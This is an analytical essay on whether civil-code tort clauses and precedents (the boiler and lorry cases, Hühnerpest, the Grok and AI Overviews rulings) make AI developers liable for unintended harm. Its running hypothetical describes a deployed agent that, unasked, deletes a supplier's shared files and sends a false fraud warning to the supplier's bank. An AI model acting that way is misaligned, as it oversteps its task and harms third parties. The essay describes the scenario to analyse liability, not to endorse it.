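# Civil-law general clauses and developer liability for unintended AI behaviour

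## What general clauses are and which AI harms are at issue

A general clause is a short, open rule in a civil code that courts fill with content case by case. The best-known example, found in some form in nearly every civil code, is the rule that whoever wrongfully harms another must make good the damage. For more than a century, judges have applied such rules to technologies that the codes never mention. It is a newer and less settled question whether they can also use them against developers of artificial intelligence (AI) when a model causes damage that nobody intended. A developer here is the company that trains a model or builds the AI system on it. The deployer is the company or person that puts the system to use, and may also be the developer.

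In a hypothetical case, developer D supplies a retailer, F, with a software agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, and F uses it to handle orders. The agent deletes order files that F shares with a supplier, S, and sends S's bank a false fraud warning. Nobody asked it to do either. In D's tests, the agent had deleted files unasked in 3 of 10,000 runs and had never sent a false warning. S spends €20,000 restoring the files and loses €200,000 in sales. S has a contract with F but not with D, and it wants D to compensate it for the full €220,000.

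### Why judges can decide cases that no statute mentions

A civil code is a statute that systematically sets out private law, the law between private persons and companies. It covers property, contracts, family, inheritance and harm done to others. The essay *Codification* traces the modern form to the Enlightenment and the Prussian code of 1794. France followed in 1804, and the German code took effect in 1900.

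Most rules in a code are detailed. For instance, Article 6.12 of the new Belgian code makes parents liable for harm that a child under 16 wrongfully causes to others, even if the parents did nothing wrong (De Rey, 2025, *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*). A judge decides liability by checking the child's age, the parents' authority and what the child did. Article 6.5, by contrast, makes people liable for damage they cause through their fault, and the judge has to work out what a careful person would have done.

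Zimmermann and Whittaker (2000) write in *Good Faith in European Contract Law* that the content of the one-line German clause on fair dealing cannot be established in the abstract, because it takes shape only as courts apply the clause. According to the usual account, set out in Martijn Hesselink's essay *The concept of good faith*, lawyers make the open norm concrete by sorting it into functions and groups of typical cases. After some decades, practitioners consult the relevant group of cases and hardly look at the clause.

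Judges have little choice about doing this work. Article 4 of the French code exposes a judge to prosecution for denial of justice if he refuses to rule because the law is silent, obscure or incomplete, while article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules for future cases. French courts reconcile these provisions by presenting each new rule as a reading of an old article, which is easier when the article is very broad. Swiss law is more explicit that judges make rules. Where neither statute nor custom supplies an answer, article 1 of the Swiss code requires the judge to apply the rule he would make if he were the legislator.

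Belgium shows how much tort law (the law of harm outside contract) courts can develop from a few open articles. It inherited the French code of 1804, which covered all of tort law in five articles, and its legislature added only one more in two centuries. The courts developed the rest, deciding what counts as fault, which damage deserves compensation and how close the causal link must be. De Rey's recent examples include a 2021 decision in which Belgium's highest civil court accepted that these articles allow a judge to order a wrongdoer to apologise, and a 2023 climate case in which the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled against the Belgian state and two of its regions. A new tort law replaced the old articles on 1 January 2025. It has 40 articles, plus 15 on defective products, and much of it wrote down what the courts already held.

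De Rey describes this way of making law as gradual, often fragmented and unstable, and open to the charge that unelected judges lack the authority for it. *Judge-Made Law* (Vogenauer, 2012) likewise treats law laid down by courts as primarily a constitutional issue. Belgian courts easily extended the old articles to new kinds of defendant and damage, but had much more trouble with new remedies. According to De Rey, they found it hard to fit preventive orders, or orders to hand over illegitimate profits, into a code that aimed only at compensation.

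### The text of the tort clauses

Six codes supply most of the material on AI. The table gives the core of each rule in condensed English.

| Code | Provision | Core of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| France | Arts. 1240 and 1241 | Any human act that harms another obliges the person whose fault brought it about to repair the harm. Negligence and carelessness count as well as deliberate acts. |
| Belgium | Arts. 6.5 and 6.6 | Everyone answers for damage that their fault causes to others. Fault is the breach of a statutory rule on specific behaviour, or of the general standard of care. |
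| Netherlands | Art. 6:162 | Whoever commits an unlawful act that is attributable to them must repair the resulting damage. An act is unlawful if it infringes a right, breaches a statutory duty or offends unwritten standards of proper social conduct. |
| Japan | Art. 709 | Whoever intentionally or negligently infringes another's right or legally protected interest must compensate the resulting damage. |
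| China | Art. 1165(1) | Whoever through fault infringes another's civil rights and interests, and so causes damage, bears liability. |
| Germany | § 823(1) | Whoever intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" must compensate the damage. |
| Germany | § 823(2) | The same duty falls on whoever culpably breaches a statute meant to protect others. |
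| Germany | § 826 | Whoever intentionally harms another in a way that offends good morals must compensate the damage. |

(The French articles bore the numbers 1382 and 1383 until 2016, and older writing uses those.)

Germany has three rows because its drafters chose not to write one broad clause. *Liability Limits in French Tort Law* (Woyciechowski, 2017) contrasts the German model of "three small clauses" with the French one, which covers any kind of damage and does not require an infringed right or damaged property. A claimant in Germany must first show that the case fits one of the three clauses.

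The contrast matters most for pure financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person, a thing or another protected right. According to the German law text *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht*, the basic tort rules protect money as such only if the defendant injured a right, breached a protective statute or intentionally caused harm against good morals. A party who breaks a contract normally owes compensation for pure financial loss, but S has no contract with D.

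So S's prospects depend a good deal on where it sues. Under the French clause, its lost sales can count as damage without further classification, although S must still prove fault and causation. Under the German one, S has to argue that the deleted files were its property or the object of some other protected right, or that D broke a protective statute. Section 826 does not apply because D plainly did not intend the harm. A narrower German rule, § 824, seems to fit the fraud warning. The *German Civil Code (BGB)* gives it the heading "Endangering credit", and it covers a person who states or spreads an untrue fact apt to endanger someone's credit. It is hard to apply to D because D itself stated nothing to any bank, and the message came from a program D had built.

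The remaining codes are closer to the French code than to the German one, to varying degrees. Under Dutch law, infringing a right is only one of three ways to act unlawfully. Another is breaching unwritten standards of proper conduct, which leaves the list of unlawful acts open. But article 6:163 excludes liability if the rule the defendant broke was not meant to protect against the kind of loss the claimant suffered. De Rey reports that the Belgian reformers considered their law victim-friendly and left out any such limit. The Japanese article originally mentioned only rights. A 2004 amendment added "legally protected interest", which the courts had already been protecting for decades. The Chinese wording, "rights and interests", is also broad.

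The wording of these texts doesn't reliably show which claims succeed. Jansen (2012), in *Law of Torts/Delict, General and Lex Aquilia*, finds that no judges are more generous with purely financial losses than the French, but that they too are often reluctant and reject such claims by finding no proper damage, no fault or no causation. Countries with stricter texts do compensate financial loss where the defendant caused it intentionally and against basic public morality, or had taken on responsibility for the victim's finances. The open clause leaves judges to exclude claims case by case, while the German list excludes many at the outset.

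### Elements of a claim, and what a court can order

The wording differs, but the elements of liability are much the same. Jansen reduces every definition of liability outside contract to a loss that the law considers worth compensating, a specific factor that justifies attributing the loss to the defendant, and a causal link between the two. This factor is usually fault, which means either intentional wrongdoing or failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take.

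Civil codes treat unlawfulness and responsibility differently. German and Dutch lawyers ask whether the act was unlawful and then, separately, whether the defendant is answerable for it. French lawyers combine both questions in the concept of *faute*. Belgium used to require that the wrong be attributable to the wrongdoer's free will. Its new code defines fault by outward conduct alone, lists criteria for judging care, and exempts defendants from liability where compliance was impossible. That exemption could be relevant to a developer who argues that nothing it might have done would have prevented the harm.

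Strict liability holds a defendant liable for a loss without any fault. European systems mostly treat it as an exception that needs its own justification, though Jansen considers the line between fault liability and strict liability misleading and sees a sliding scale instead. In China, strict liability applies only where a statute specifically provides for it.

Nearly all of this concerns damages, which are meant to make up for past harm by putting the victim where it would have been without the wrong, usually with money but sometimes by restoring what was lost. An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or not to repeat it, and it often requires no fault. Under § 1004 of the German code, for example, an owner whose property faces further interference can demand that the interference stop, even if no one was careless. German courts have extended this rule to the other rights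 that § 823(1) protects.

For S the difference is worth exactly €220,000, because an injunction might stop the agent from writing to S's bank again but would not return any of the money. For D the injunction may be the heavier burden. A one-off payment may be a tolerable business cost, but an order never to repeat a behaviour can be hard to obey if D does not know why the model produced it.

Two more general clauses come up in arguments about AI. The first is abuse of rights, which means using a legal right to harm others, or for a purpose or in a way that the law does not protect. *Abuse of Law* (Ranieri, 2012) distinguishes a subjective version, which requires reprehensible intent on the part of the right-holder, from an objective one, which requires only that the use went beyond the purpose of the right.

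Good faith is the duty of people in a contract or similar relationship to deal fairly and to consider each other's interests. *Good Faith* (Ranieri 2012) shows that German judges have used it to act almost as legislators and create whole new doctrines, while French courts have confined it to contractual relations and used it sparingly.

### Three grades of emergent harm

Emergent harm is harm from model behaviour that the developer neither intended nor specifically predicted. Machine-learning researchers also call abilities "emergent" when they appear as models grow, but the legal sense does not depend on model size. The invented case is hard because neither D nor F asked the agent to look for fraud or report it. If F had asked for this and the agent had reported the wrong company, the case would be closer to an ordinary one of a badly used tool.

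The definition covers situations in which the developer knew very different amounts, and a rule that suits one may be quite wrong for another.

*Known failures* are failures of a familiar kind whose next instance nobody can predict. False statements are the standard example. Developers of language models know that their models will sometimes produce confident falsehoods about real people, but no one can tell in advance which person a falsehood will concern or which question will prompt it.

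*Observed behaviours* are particular things that a system has already done, in testing or in use, such as the deletion of files. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a single customer could use the agent for months without seeing an unrequested deletion. But if the rate in use matches the rate in testing, a million runs will produce about 300 of them. D could therefore have worked out in advance that there would be victims, though not that S would be one of them.

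*Novel behaviours* are of a kind never seen before. The false fraud warning seems to be one, since it never occurred in 10,000 test runs. But if the true rate were 3 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no false warning would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, D's tests cannot rule out that the agent sends false warnings nearly as often as it was observed to delete files. The tests show that the behaviour is rare under test conditions, but they do not show that it cannot happen, and test conditions may differ from those in F's business.

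Which grade a failure falls into also depends on how it is described. The message to the bank is a familiar kind of failure if it is described as "a false statement about a company", but a novel one if it is described as "an unrequested report to a third party's bank", and both descriptions are accurate. A court also has to choose whose knowledge counts, because something that D has never seen may be common knowledge at another laboratory. Much of the legal argument about foreseeability is about which description to use and whose knowledge to consider.

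### What the statutes leave open

As of December 2026, no legislature in the EU, China or Japan has passed a general rule on who pays for harm caused by AI. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies but gives victims no claim for damages. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must carry into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software along with every other product. Belgium rewrote its entire tort law during these debates without adding any rules specific to AI, though De Rey points out that the new book has a chapter where such rules could be added.

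China has no comprehensive AI law either. Its Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they are guidance to courts on existing law, neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, but with considerable practical authority. In them, the court deliberately makes fault under a general clause, article 1165(1), the default for harm done by AI, unless existing law provides otherwise. Japan's 2025 AI statute promotes research and use but contains no rule on compensation, so victims there must rely on article 709 and the general law on defective products.

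That leaves the codes, and lawyers disagree about how to use them. The most confident think the codes can cover AI as they covered earlier technologies, with courts developing a new group of cases under the existing wording. On a stronger version of this view, a model's output is the company's own act, so D would be in the same legal position as if an employee had written to the bank. Others accept the general clause but insist on its central condition, that developers are liable only for proven carelessness, which unpredicted behaviour does not by itself establish. A last group thinks legislatures, not judges, should decide who bears the risks of a whole industry.

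## The view that the codes can absorb a new technology

The most confident lawyers point out that the rules that apply to D never mentioned machines. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, calls liability rules technology-neutral because they apply to horse-drawn coaches and steam engines just as they do to ships and motor vehicles. For Wagner, fault liability covers any human activity, whether a careless defendant used a tool, ran a conventional machine or built an autonomous digital system. On this view, D was subject to liability law on the day it released its agent, even without an AI statute.

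Wagner does see something new in these systems. They don't follow a fixed script, so their users have hardly any influence on what they do in a given situation. But the manufacturer programmed the system and usually keeps some control through updates. Wagner concludes that the law should put pressure on manufacturers rather than users, which makes D a more natural target for liability than F.

Lior (2024), in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, says that tort doctrines have always coped with innovation because they are "inherently flexible", and extends the point to systems whose workings neither the user nor the programmer can follow. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is a little more cautious and calls for targeted refinements instead of an overhaul. One is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, although Herbosch concedes that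 the usual distinction between design and manufacturing defects does not fit AI neatly.

Some French judges are already preparing to apply the existing code to AI. In June 2025 the Cour d'appel de Paris published *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA* (2025), a short guide for practitioners on compensation for economic losses from AI. It treats the ordinary fault articles as applicable and identifies proof of causation as the likely main difficulty. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made causation easier to prove by creating a presumption. The guide suggests that judges could fill part of that gap themselves, because the code already lets them infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent indications. This analysis is prospective, as the guide acknowledges, since there is no settled case law on AI.

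East Asian lawyers describe their own law in similar terms. According to the Association Henri Capitant's *Rapport sud-coréen* (2025), South Korea applies its civil code and its product liability statute to AI harm and has no special liability laws for it, though members of parliament have proposed some. The association's *Rapport chinois* (2025) sums up the Chinese model as extending existing law and regulating flexibly.

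Supporters of this view usually claim that courts can deal with AI using the texts they have, because courts have done the same with earlier machines. Few claim that no statute will ever be necessary. Wagner, for example, welcomed the plan to rewrite the EU's product liability rules and doubted only whether AI needed a second directive of its own. The evidence that courts can manage with existing texts comes mostly from France and Germany.

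### France: a boiler and a lorry

Article 1384 of the French code, now article 1242, began with a general statement that people are liable not only for harm from their own acts but also for harm from persons in their charge and things in their keeping. Detailed rules on parents, employers, teachers, animals and collapsing buildings followed. Piret (1958) explains in *La responsabilité du fait des choses inanimées en droit français* that the drafters meant the statement as an introduction to those rules. For about sixty-five years, neither courts nor scholars gave it any effect of its own.

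The first attempt to use the introductory sentence came in Belgium, which had the same code. A boiler explosion had killed or injured many workers, and no statute covered accidents at work. Under the case law of the time, an injured worker or his relatives received nothing unless they proved the employer's fault. A deputy prosecutor in Brussels named Faider argued that the sentence created a presumption of fault against the employer, as keeper of the boiler. The court of first instance agreed in 1871. The appeal court also made the employer pay, but it ignored the new theory and relied on specific faults, which Piret remarks it found only with great effort. Belgium's highest court rejected the theory outright in 1889.

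The decisive French case concerned Teffaine, a mechanic killed when the boiler of a steam tug exploded. Quimbee's *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine*, a case summary, traces the explosion to a badly welded pipe. The first court dismissed the claim against the tug's owners because nobody had shown that they were at fault. Teffaine's widow appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal held the owners liable and ordered Oriolle, the engine's builder, to reimburse them. The Ministry of Justice then urged the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, to overturn this decision because of its broad implications. On 16 June 1896 the court instead accepted the idea that Faider had tried in Brussels, that the keeper of a thing is presumed to be at fault when it does harm. The victim no longer had to prove carelessness.

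A French statute of 9 April 1898 took accidents at work out of the code's rule on things, according to a law course by UNJF, a French online university. French workers had therefore needed the new reading for less than two years. In Belgium, the highest court accepted the presumption in May 1904, only after the legislature had protected injured workers in 1903. The workers for whom Faider had devised the presumption no longer needed it by then.

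But the French courts kept the rule and began to apply it to other accidents. For three decades lawyers argued about its limits, such as whether it covered only defective or dangerous things, and whether it covered a thing that someone was operating. Fire insurers, alarmed by the rule's expansion, pressed the legislature to intervene. A law of 7 November 1922 restored the requirement to prove fault where a fire spread from one person's property to another's. Piret reports that legal scholars generally disapproved of the law.

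A case about a road accident settled most of the argument. On 22 April 1925 a lorry hit and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. The lower court refused to apply the rule on things, reasoning that a vehicle under a driver's control was not itself the source of the accident unless it was defective. The girl's side therefore had to prove that the driver was at fault.

On 13 February 1930 the Cour de cassation, with all its chambers sitting together, quashed this decision. It held that the code does not distinguish between things under human operation and other things. The thing did not need to be defective either, because liability attaches to the keeping of the thing and not to the thing itself. The court also replaced the phrase "presumption of fault" with "presumption of liability". Since then, a keeper has been able to escape liability only by proving force majeure (an overwhelming event)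 or some other outside cause for which the keeper is not responsible. A keeper cannot escape liability by proving that they took every care or that the cause of the accident remains unknown.

Fault had become very hard to prove once machines caused much of the harm, as mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur* explains, and the judges removed the difficulty by treating an introductory sentence in the code as a rule. By 1958 Piret could list locomotives, handcarts, golf clubs, footballs, soda siphons, medical needles and falling cliffs among the things to which courts had applied it. Wagner describes the result as "something like a general clause of strict liability". If courts could draw all of this from a single sentence written in 1804, the argument runs, they can surely use the same code to deal with software.

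The judges settled the rule for road accidents in 1930, but the legislature passed a special statute for them in 1985. A law course at the Université d'Orléans describes this as a regular pattern. Once a type of thing starts to cause widespread harm, as cars and manufactured products did, the legislature writes a special regime with the cost of compensation in mind, and the code's rule becomes a fallback.

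### Germany: a rotten tree and a contaminated vaccine

German judges had to apply the narrower text of § 823, and it was unclear at first whether a person could be liable under it for failing to act.

The question came up two years after the code took effect. An old, rotten tree beside a public road fell and damaged the claimant's land. The Prussian treasury was responsible for its upkeep. The appeal court in Marienwerder dismissed the claim because it thought the new code imposed no general liability for omissions. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, disagreed in 1902 (Braun, 2015, *Die Verkehrssicherungspflicht*). It held that owners are liable for damage caused by their things to the extent that they should have prevented it with fair regard for the interests of others.

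The courts developed the *Verkehrssicherungspflicht*, or safety duty, from this decision. Whoever creates a source of danger, or is responsible for one, must take the necessary precautions to protect others from it. The term still does not appear in any statute. Over more than a century, judges have worked out case by case what the duty requires for roads, trees, car parks and much else. Legislatures have mostly left this to the courts, though they have occasionally set a stricter standard, as a Berlin statute does for street repairs.

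According to Braun, the Reichsgericht applied the duty sparingly for decades and the Bundesgerichtshof became much stricter from the 1950s at the latest, but by 2015 the courts seemed to be relaxing it again. One of his recent examples has some bearing on D's case. Poplars tend to shed healthy branches, and one such branch damaged a parked car. A regional appeal court thought that the town should at least have put up a warning sign. In 2014 the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed the claim because people have to accept the risk of a natural break without any prior sign, even with species that are more prone to it. D could make much the same argument about a deletion that happens in 3 of 10,000 runs. S would answer that the AI system, unlike the poplar, was designed.

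The case closest to AI concerned a vaccine. On 19 November 1963 a vet inoculated the birds on a chicken farm against fowl pest. Within days the disease broke out and more than 4,000 chickens died. Other farms that used the same batch also had outbreaks. Laboratories found bacteria and live viruses in some of the bottles. The manufacturer had filled its larger bottles by hand in a room with ultraviolet light, while a sealed apparatus filled the smaller ones. The manufacturer's own expert thought it very likely that bacteria had entered during the hand-filling, and possible that they had reactivated the virus. But he said this could have happened even if everyone had taken the required precautions.

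Under the old rules the farmer would probably have lost. She had no contract with the manufacturer, and in tort she would have had to prove its fault. In 1956 the same court had held that defects in production raise no presumption of fault against the manufacturer. Employers could often escape liability for a worker's mistake by showing they had chosen and supervised the worker properly.

In its *Hühnerpest* decision (1968), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected most of the ways around these obstacles that it considered. It refused to extend the vet's contract to the farmer, to treat the maker's label and advertising as a promise to users, or to derive a duty from the code's clause on good faith. The legal scholar Diederichsen had argued that existing law already made manufacturers liable without fault. The court replied that only the legislator may extend strict liability in this way.

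The court did change the burden of proof. A victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the manufacturer must then explain how the defect arose and prove that it was not to blame. The court gave two reasons. First, a manufacturer organises and oversees its own production, whereas an outsider cannot tell whether a defect came from bad management, a worker's mistake or a flaw that nobody could have foreseen. Second, if the cause remains unknown but lies within the manufacturer's sphere, it is fair for the manufacturer to bear the risk of being unable to clear itself. The judges modelled this change on a rule already in the code, which placed a similar burden on the possessor of a collapsing building.

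The vaccine company could not meet the burden of proof. Its expert called the hand-filling method tolerable but outdated and suggested several improvements. The court found that these would not have been technically or financially excessive and might have prevented the contamination.

Later decisions filled in the details. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law — Product Liability (Produkthaftung)*, a list of translated judgments, includes a 1972 ruling on inadequate warnings about an anaesthetic and a 1988 ruling on an exploding drinks bottle. In 1968 the court had left open whether small businesses should bear the reversed burden of proof, but in 1991 it applied that burden to a restaurant whose wedding meal had given guests salmonella.

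The European legislature followed in 1985 with the first Product Liability Directive, which made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It made little difference for the first few decades. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, report that lawyers in most member states widely ignored it because victims already had other routes to compensation. This is probably the best evidence for the view that the codes can absorb a new technology.

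Cars are evidence against this view. The German legislature passed a strict-liability statute for them on 3 May 1909, almost twenty-one years before the Jand'heur ruling, so German judges did not have to extend an old clause to cover them. Von Gadow, in *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung*, credits the statute with taming the automobile. Airships had no such statute, and in 1912 the Reichsgericht required fault, as the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law — Strict Liability Act* records.

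### How well AI fits the precedents

Like the chicken farmer, S cannot investigate what happened on the manufacturer's side. It cannot inspect the model, the training data or D's test records, and it will not know about the 3 deletions in 10,000 runs unless D discloses them. The Bundesgerichtshof relied partly on what manufacturers know, but it also assigned them the risk of causes that stay unknown within their own sphere. D may have no better idea than S why its agent wrote to the bank, whereas the vaccine company could at least find out how bacteria get into a bottle. On the court's reasoning, D's inability to explain its model still counts against D. The Jand'heur ruling leads to a similar result for keepers.

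AI also resembles the earlier technologies in how predictable its harms are. Like D with its deletions, a boiler maker or a haulage firm could be fairly sure that accidents would happen without knowing who the victims would be. Courts did not treat this as a reason to deny victims compensation.

The defect is harder to identify. In 1963 a bad bottle differed physically from a good one. Laboratories could find the virus in leftover stock, and the part of the batch without bacteria did no damage. D's agent has no bad batch, because the software that deleted S's files is the same software that ran 9,997 times in testing without an unrequested deletion. S would have to show either that the whole product is defective because of something it does very rarely or, as Herbosch's proposal would allow, that the behaviour comes from a flaw in the training data. The German reversal of the burden of proof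 doesn't apply until S proves a defect.

Causes may also be difficult to separate. Everyone agreed that a pipe had burst or a lorry had hit a child, but D's agent worked with F's instructions, F's other software and files that S had supplied, any of which might have contributed. Koch and colleagues warn that where AI devices constantly exchange data, it may be impossible in practice to identify a single cause, and lawmakers may then have to rethink how to divide the loss.

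The harm also differs. The French cases involved a dead mechanic and an injured child, and the German ones damaged land and several thousand dead chickens, whereas S has lost files and sales. The *Hühnerpest* judges noted a common complaint that tort claims against manufacturers do not generally cover purely economic damage, and the reversal of the burden of proof left that limit in place. If a German court decides that S's files are not property or another protected right, D's inability to explain its agent does not help S under § 823(1). Even under the broader French code, the major extensions of liability came in cases of death and injury, where sympathy for the victim was strongest. Koch and colleagues add that the debate about AI liability has also concentrated on injury and property damage, and has mostly passed over harms such as discrimination by a biased recruitment system.

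The French rule may also make the wrong company liable. It holds the keeper liable, and since 1941 the Cour de cassation has defined the keeper as whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In the Teffaine case, the tug's owners had to pay the widow, and the builder only had to reimburse them. F, which runs the agent, is the closest equivalent to the owners today. The Cour d'appel de Paris suggests that judges could distinguish control over a system's structure from control over its behaviour, and divide liability between the AI provider and the company that deploys the system accordingly. This might make D liable, provided that a model counts as a "thing".

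These changes were slow. The Belgian courts accepted the presumption 33 years after the Brussels boiler judgment, and the Jand'heur ruling came nearly 34 years after the Teffaine decision. The German safety duty was recognisable by 1902 but had little effect for about half a century. The fowl pest decision came twelve years after the Bundesgerichtshof refused to presume fault. Each time, people were injured before the law changed. Piret writes that before 1896 most victims of French work accidents went without compensation because they could not prove their employer's fault. De Rey credits the courts with the long life of the old tort articles, but that long life is little evidence of how the first victims fared.

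A defender of this view can reply that courts already have the presumptions, the safety duties and the reversed burden, and that applying them to software is a smaller step than inventing them was. That seems right, and it is the best reason to expect faster progress this time. Even so, the lorry case and the vaccine case each took about five years from the injury to the final judgment, and developers often replace a model within months. A legal rule can outlast the product that gave rise to it, as the Jand'heur rule did, but evidence is more easily lost. In 1963 the laboratories could test the leftover bottles, but the court's expert will have nothing to test if D does not keep the old version of its agent and the logs of what it did for F.

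## The view that a model's output is the company's own act

S would have an easier case if it did not have to find out why the agent wrote to its bank. In a product liability claim S must identify a defect, and under the French rule on things it must identify a keeper. But if the message counts as D's own statement, D is responsible for it much as it would be for a letter signed by its managing director. German courts have come close to this position in disputes about software-generated false statements about real people and companies.

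They rely on §§ 823(1) and 1004 of the civil code. The courts count the right of personality, which covers reputation, among the other rights that § 823(1) protects. Companies and associations have a version of it that protects their standing. The no-fault injunction under § 1004 is available against any *Störer* (interferer), meaning anyone who has caused or threatens to cause an interference.

A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect one willingly contributes to somebody else's violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that merely shows links to other people's pages is an indirect interferer and becomes liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. Companies that run AI systems would like to be treated as indirect interferers too.

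### Google's search suggestions

Google's autocomplete suggests search terms as the user types. In May 2010 the founder of a company selling food supplements and cosmetics entered his own name, and Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He and the company sued, saying that he had no connection with either and that no search result showed one. The courts in Cologne dismissed the claim. The appeal court thought users would take a suggestion to mean only that other people had searched for those words, or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true.

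The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) disagreed in *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013). It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, because the program picks frequent combinations that are meant to be useful. The suggestions therefore conveyed some factual link between the man and fraud. The court also held that this statement came directly from Google, because Google's own program had analysed users' searches and combined the words. Google therefore could not use the exemption that German law then gave to companies storing other people's content.

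But the judges held that Google could be blamed only for taking too few precautions. They regarded developing and using the software as a legitimate business, and noted that a defamatory combination arises only if users have searched in a certain way. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, search engines had no general duty to check suggestions in advance. In principle, Google became responsible once it knew of a violation, and then had to prevent further ones. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne for a new decision.

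Under this ruling, a program's output can be the company's own content even though the company is not liable for it from the start. That would not help S much, because S could not complain about the false fraud warning until after the bank had received it.

### Grok's claim about Campact

Twelve years later, a court in Hamburg dealt with a case about Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with a note that a high share of its money came from the federal government. The answer cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

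The Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) issued an injunction against xAI on 23 September (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the claim was damaging to Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing, so the court treated the claim as false.

The judges dealt only briefly with the fact that an AI system had written the post. They thought users of X would not discount a statement for that reason and would, if anything, give it more weight, because Grok describes its answers as fact-based. They held xAI responsible as operator of the account, and found that by presenting the posts there it had at least adopted them as its own.

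Adoption is an established idea in German press law. A publisher that visibly takes responsibility for someone else's statement is liable as if it had made the statement itself. The court applied this idea to Grok, so it could leave open whose statement the post originally was. The judges also did not discuss whether anyone at xAI had known of the post, or whether Campact had complained before going to court.

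The order is weak authority, however. The court issued it as an interim measure without a hearing, in a dispute it valued at €10,000, and nobody had argued xAI's side. If xAI had contested the case, the judges would have had to explain why the autocomplete ruling, which made liability depend on knowledge, did not apply.

An apparent second Hamburg ruling from early 2026 is probably the Campact ruling. *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, a March 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes a decision about Grok and a German association that had supposedly received government funding. Those are the facts of the Campact case.

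### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

LG München I (2026) gives the most detailed reasoning, in a judgment of 28 May on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a generative model writes above the ordinary search results. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). In January 2026, the overview for this search began with a yes and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It went on to mention subscription traps, frequent changes of name and unanswered letters. It also linked the publishers to unrelated firms and advised readers on what to do.

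Google argued that it was only displaying third-party information and could be liable at most as an indirect interferer, after notice of an obvious violation. The court decided that Google was a direct interferer and that the overview was Google's own content.

It began with the overview's wording. Ordinary search results are links and short extracts, whereas the overview evaluated the material in its own words. It confirmed the user's suspicion, listed the features of the supposed scam and ended with recommendations, a structure that none of the linked pages had. This alone would be a fairly weak reason to hold Google responsible. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comment, points out that search engines have always ranked and arranged information automatically, and doubts that putting it into natural language should make such a difference.

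LG München I gave more weight to the claims that appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of changing names. The overview's first source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. Grünecker's objection has little force here, because Google was not rearranging anyone's information. For other claims, Google could point to complaints on review sites, but the court held it responsible for those claims too because it had put them into words the reviewers had not used.

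The court's third reason was that Google controlled the AI system. Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court did not mean that Google controlled each sentence, and nobody at Google had chosen the words about the publishers or known of them in advance. The court added that Google could check the overviews, if only by automated means, by comparing them with the pages they were based on.

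Google also relied on earlier decisions that protected search engines. In 2018 the BGH refused to impose a general duty to check search results, because people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines. LG München I replied that people could manage without AI Overviews, since the ordinary links already make the mass of data usable. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The court also distinguished overviews from autocomplete, because it considered a suggested search term part of a question and an overview an answer.

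Google also argued that sensible users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. LG München I accepted that users might be able to do this, but not that it relieved Google of liability. It compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper, where the publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even though the article inside might correct the impression. The overview was a complete statement and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

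The argument that matters most for other kinds of AI harm was perhaps that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, there would be no remedy against statements that were not obviously false. The same is true of S, since no human wrote the fraud warning. But this argument supports only requiring somebody to stop such statements, not requiring the developer to pay for harm it could not have prevented.

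The court then rejected Google's defence under the EU's Digital Services Act, which exempts hosting companies from liability for other people's content until they learn that it is illegal. The exemption did not apply because Google had gone beyond hosting. Even where it does apply, the Act lets national courts order a company to end an infringement. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, concludes more generally that a provider can rely on such exemptions only to a limited extent, if at all, once its AI output counts as its own statement.

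### What the Munich court left open

The Munich judgment left open whether Google is liable for every false overview from the moment it appears, although commentators sometimes describe it as if it had established this. The judges said that it might be worth considering a duty to check that arises only after someone has pointed out a possible violation. They did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained on 2 February, first by email and then, when Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address, through its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

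LG München I left open whether a company is liable for a false statement before anyone complains, but it rejected Google's narrower proposal that it should have to act only on obvious violations. Unlike the operator of an ordinary search engine, Google could check its overview against the sources without contacting any website owners. Grünecker thinks this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies in practice than whose statement it was.

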